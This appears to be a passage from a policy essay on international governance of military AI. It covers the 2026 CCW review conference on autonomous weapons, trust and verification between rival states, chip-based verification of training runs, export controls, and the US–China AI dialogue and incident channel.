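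### Preparing for a treaty or replacing one

States in the expert group on autonomous weapons have long disputed whether voluntary measures would prepare for a treaty or replace one. Pakistan, like the Non-Aligned Movement, fears they would replace one, and argued in 2023 that the measures only make sense as a complement to binding rules. Ten delegations that proposed a road map to a new protocol in 2022 had the same concern. A Russian working paper from that year mentions the measures simply as part of regional and global collective security. The United Kingdom expects any future treaty to need the measures and said they did not rule one out.

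The fear that voluntary measures will replace a treaty is reasonable, since a government that opposes a treaty can cite them to show that it is acting. But the step-by-step approach that Türkiye prefers has a precedent. European states went from voluntary notices at Helsinki to on-site inspections at Stockholm in eleven years. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda also describes such measures as a possible baseline for binding ones. The precedent only shows that voluntary measures can lead to binding ones if governments want them to, and some governments do not want that for autonomous weapons.

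The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Its expert group's 2023 mandate had been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries declared the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

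It was not enough, because the convention works by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. They decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

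Løvold considers this a failure that gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. He is right about the veto, but the new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one because states are now supposed to draw up an instrument rather than just elements of one.

An earlier draft from the same night might have eased the dispute over confidence-building. It provided for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", so one text could have contained both prohibitions and voluntary measures. The final wording doesn't exclude such an instrument, but it doesn't guarantee the binding rules that Pakistan wanted voluntary measures to complement.

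Any rules states write will apply to autonomous weapons but are unlikely to cover early-warning systems or the software that advises commanders, where many of the risks of miscalculation arise. States are not negotiating a treaty on those uses, so the objection that voluntary measures would replace a treaty is weaker there.

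## Trust and verification between rival states

Without a treaty, rival states that make promises about early-warning software or the programs that advise commanders will have to judge for themselves whether to believe each other. In the last session of the 2025 conference, six disarmament ambassadors discussed what might help.

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands said that trust is fragile and that states build it slowly through sustained dialogue. According to Afina and Mannsperger, he wanted states to share their methods for assessing risks. He also called for rigorous testing and evaluation under realistic conditions, so that armed forces find out how a system fails before they deploy it.

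*Trust by Design?* (Marijan 2025), a policy brief for a Canadian think tank, distinguishes trust in a system from trust between states. Testing builds the first more than the second, because news of careful tests suggests to a rival both that accidents are less likely and that the weapons will work.

Song Si-jin of the Republic of Korea said that diplomats could learn from earlier arms control, but that frameworks designed for weapons of mass destruction might not fit AI. He wanted states to face the differences openly instead of relying on familiar analogies. Such analogies are popular among scholars. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear field for lessons on governing AI.

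Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan said that legitimate and effective rules need the participation of every region, countries at different levels of development, and the states with significant military and technological capacity. On another panel, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy gave a practical reason for including everyone, arguing that a state that had no part in writing a framework has a motive to contest it and good standing to do so.

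Shen Jian of China called trust a scarce resource and partly blamed export controls. Beijing sees controls on advanced technology as an attempt to contain China, a view strengthened by reports that Washington presses other countries to join in. Asked for one action that would build trust, Shen said states needed to "define a line of national security in terms of export control", as Maigné (2025) reports in *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*. He presumably meant a limit on what governments may restrict in the name of security.

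Marijan writes that the Dutch, Italian, Korean and Pakistani ambassadors agreed with Shen on the need to build trust and argued for multilateralism. States can agree on these aims much more easily than on which chips a government may refuse to sell.

### The glossary problem

Rivals can also misunderstand each other's promises because of the words they use. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, speaking earlier the same day, gave an example from unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists. Chinese uses one term, *anquan*, for both "AI safety" and "AI security", while in English "safety" usually refers to accidents and "security" to attacks. The two sides also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently.

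Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to report serious *anquan* incidents to each other. The Chinese word can mean either safety or security, so American officials might expect reports of malfunctions only, while Chinese officials also expected reports of hacking. If the Americans then did not report an intrusion, they would be keeping the agreement as they understood it, but the Chinese side would suspect concealment.

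Xiao concluded that governance requires a shared glossary written by people from several disciplines. Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry likewise called inconsistent terms a concrete obstacle to agreeing on norms. Measures about behaviour may not require a shared glossary, as the outer space measures suggest, but incident reporting does, because each side has to know what it has promised to report.

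Michael Karimian of Microsoft told the conference that reliability needs measurable thresholds as well as a common definition. Two armies could define "reliable" in the same words while one accepts one error in a hundred cases and the other only one in ten thousand.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue in September 2026, but American and Chinese accounts describe its subject differently. The White House said that the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the agreement, refers only to artificial intelligence. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude the software in today's drones and command posts.

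### Baek's case for building trust first

In a five-minute talk shortly before the ambassadors met, Joon Baek of Columbia University argued that states cannot yet verify promises about AI and should invest in confidence-building measures until verification becomes politically and technically possible. He based this argument on a comparison with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear activity leaves physical traces that other states can detect without cooperation. An underground test, for example, registers on seismometers in distant countries. Baek said AI leaves no equivalent trace, and that its development is more open and has quite different barriers to entry. David Sully, the head of Advai, who used to work for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, made a similar point at the conference. He called the policing of international rules on AI "the bit nobody wants to address".

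This premise is strong for software that runs on a drone or in a headquarters. It is weaker for the training of very large models, which requires data centres and power supplies that satellites can see, although satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less clear-cut, because a finished warhead in a bunker is hard to detect from a distance.

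Baek also said that the available evidence is ambiguous. A machine may behave intelligently without using AI, and a state may own suitable hardware without having deployed any AI on it. Jeroen van der Vlugt, a Dutch official, gave an example at the same conference. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships has aimed at incoming missiles largely on its own for almost 25 years, but it runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not count as AI.

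How much this matters depends on what a state promises. If a navy promises that its guns will not fire at aircraft without an order, its neighbours care whether the guns fire but have little reason to care what kind of algorithm aims them. Likewise, a limit on the number of chips in a data centre would not require proof of what the chips do.

Digital forensics, the examination of a system's code, logs and memory, would be the most direct way to check. Baek objected that it needs more openness than exists between the main AI powers, which is hard to dispute. Better relations might not end the secrecy, because anyone who learns in detail how a targeting system works also learns how to deceive it, and the details could leak to a third country.

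Baek concluded from these premises that verification has to follow trust. If taken as a general rule, this conflicts with Cold War history. *Cold War to Code War*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. Under the first agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's missile launchers because they distrusted each other, and neither had to let inspectors in.

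However, the satellites worked because launchers are large and visible, so SALT supports Baek's premise about physical traces, although it counts against his conclusion. The on-site inspections in the Stockholm Document are a better test because, unlike the satellites, they required consent. The blocs accepted them while still rivals, but only after years of voluntary notices.

Marijan describes trust as both a condition for rules and a result of keeping them, which suggests a less rigid order than Baek's. States could agree to check something small, then decide from that experience whether to check more. Baek is probably right that confidence-building measures should come first for military AI in the next few years, but he goes too far if he means that states must trust each other before they verify anything.

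### What computer chips could reveal

The most promising place to start is computing hardware, which Baek considered easier to govern than the data and algorithms that AI also depends on. Chips have serial numbers, only a few companies make them, and governments already control their export.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined a method for verifying how AI models are trained. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could later check whether the records explain the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

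Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a state declares 100,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, and a snapshot from any of the 1,000 would expose the run, the chance that they miss it is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Inspectors would catch the violation about 95% of the time after checking only 0.3% of the chips. But if the state used 1,000 undeclared chips, inspectors would find nothing even if they examined all 100,000 declared chips. The scheme therefore depends above all on a complete list of chips.

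Such a list would be hard to compile. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that governments have no monopoly on the chips needed for advanced models, and that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. It also cited repeated evasion of American export controls. The design of the chips is another difficulty, because if an American company writes the software that saves the snapshots, Chinese officials may suspect that the software also sends them elsewhere.

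Hardware checks somewhat weaken Baek's argument, because they would require much less openness than a full forensic examination. But they are best suited to limits on training, and many promises about military AI concern how people use a finished system, which may run on only a few chips.

| Promise | What a rival could observe alone | What it would need access to check |
|---|---|---|
| To announce exercises with uncrewed ships | When and where the ships sail | Whether software or a remote crew steers them |
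| To keep training runs below a size limit | Large data centres and their power supply | Chip lists and training records |
| To have a person review every target | Almost nothing | Decision logs, which their owner could alter |

The promise to review every target is closest to what governments have been willing to say in public, and it is the hardest to check.

### Export controls and the tracking of chips

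Baek's proposal to start with hardware conflicts with Shen's complaint about export controls. Chips are easier to track partly because exporting governments restrict their sale and want to know where they end up, and China regards these controls as a cause of distrust. In October 2025, Shen also told the General Assembly's First Committee that a Chinese-sponsored resolution urges states to lift excessive export controls, and that regulating military AI would help to build mutual trust (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*).

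Governments that restrict exports usually answer that the technology could strengthen the importing country's armed forces. China also restricts exports on security grounds. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, names national security among its purposes, and an arms control white paper on its Foreign Ministry's website has an annex on the country's export-control rules. The law makes it harder for Beijing to object to such controls in principle, but Beijing can still argue that particular American restrictions are excessive. Shen's "line of national security" would have to mark which restrictions are excessive.

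In principle, states could track chips without restricting their sale. Under export controls the seller monitors the buyer, whereas in a mutual register both sides would declare their chips, including those in American data centres. China would still have a reason to hesitate, because an honest declaration might reveal which chips it had obtained despite the controls.

A government might accept that exposure in return for better access to technology. The early nuclear age offers a partial precedent. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay by a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how President Eisenhower presented his 1953 proposal for the agency as a way to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States was also competing for leadership in the field. It took more than a decade after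 the Second World War to set up the agency.

A similar bargain over chips seems a long way off. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to improved relations.

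### Talks between China and the United States

For the 2026 conference, UNIDIR scheduled half an hour on American–Chinese norms for AI and national security. The speakers were Xiao, Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation, and R. David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution. There were two closing panels, one of diplomats from Russia, Brazil and Egypt, and one of Shen, Song and the French ambassador, Anne Lazar-Sury. The programme lists no American diplomat on either.

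The American government has been more willing to talk to China directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials valued such talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support in Washington for the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less in them.

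China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security.

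This channel is a cooperation measure much like those on UNIDIR's lists, and two rivals agreed to it without first settling how to verify each other's reports. Its military value will depend on which officials answer it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been its main American spokesman, and trade negotiators held the first dialogue. A warning that passed through finance and trade ministries would probably reach an air-defence commander too late.

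The extent of American commitment is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said when he agreed to the channel that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent was more positive on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, which is close to what in den Bosch had recommended in Geneva.

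After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he describes it, the agreement covers far more than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. An officer would count as "involved" whether they approved a list of targets in a few seconds or spent an hour checking a single target. The two governments could make the promise more informative, without admitting inspectors, by telling each other at which stage a person decides and with what information.
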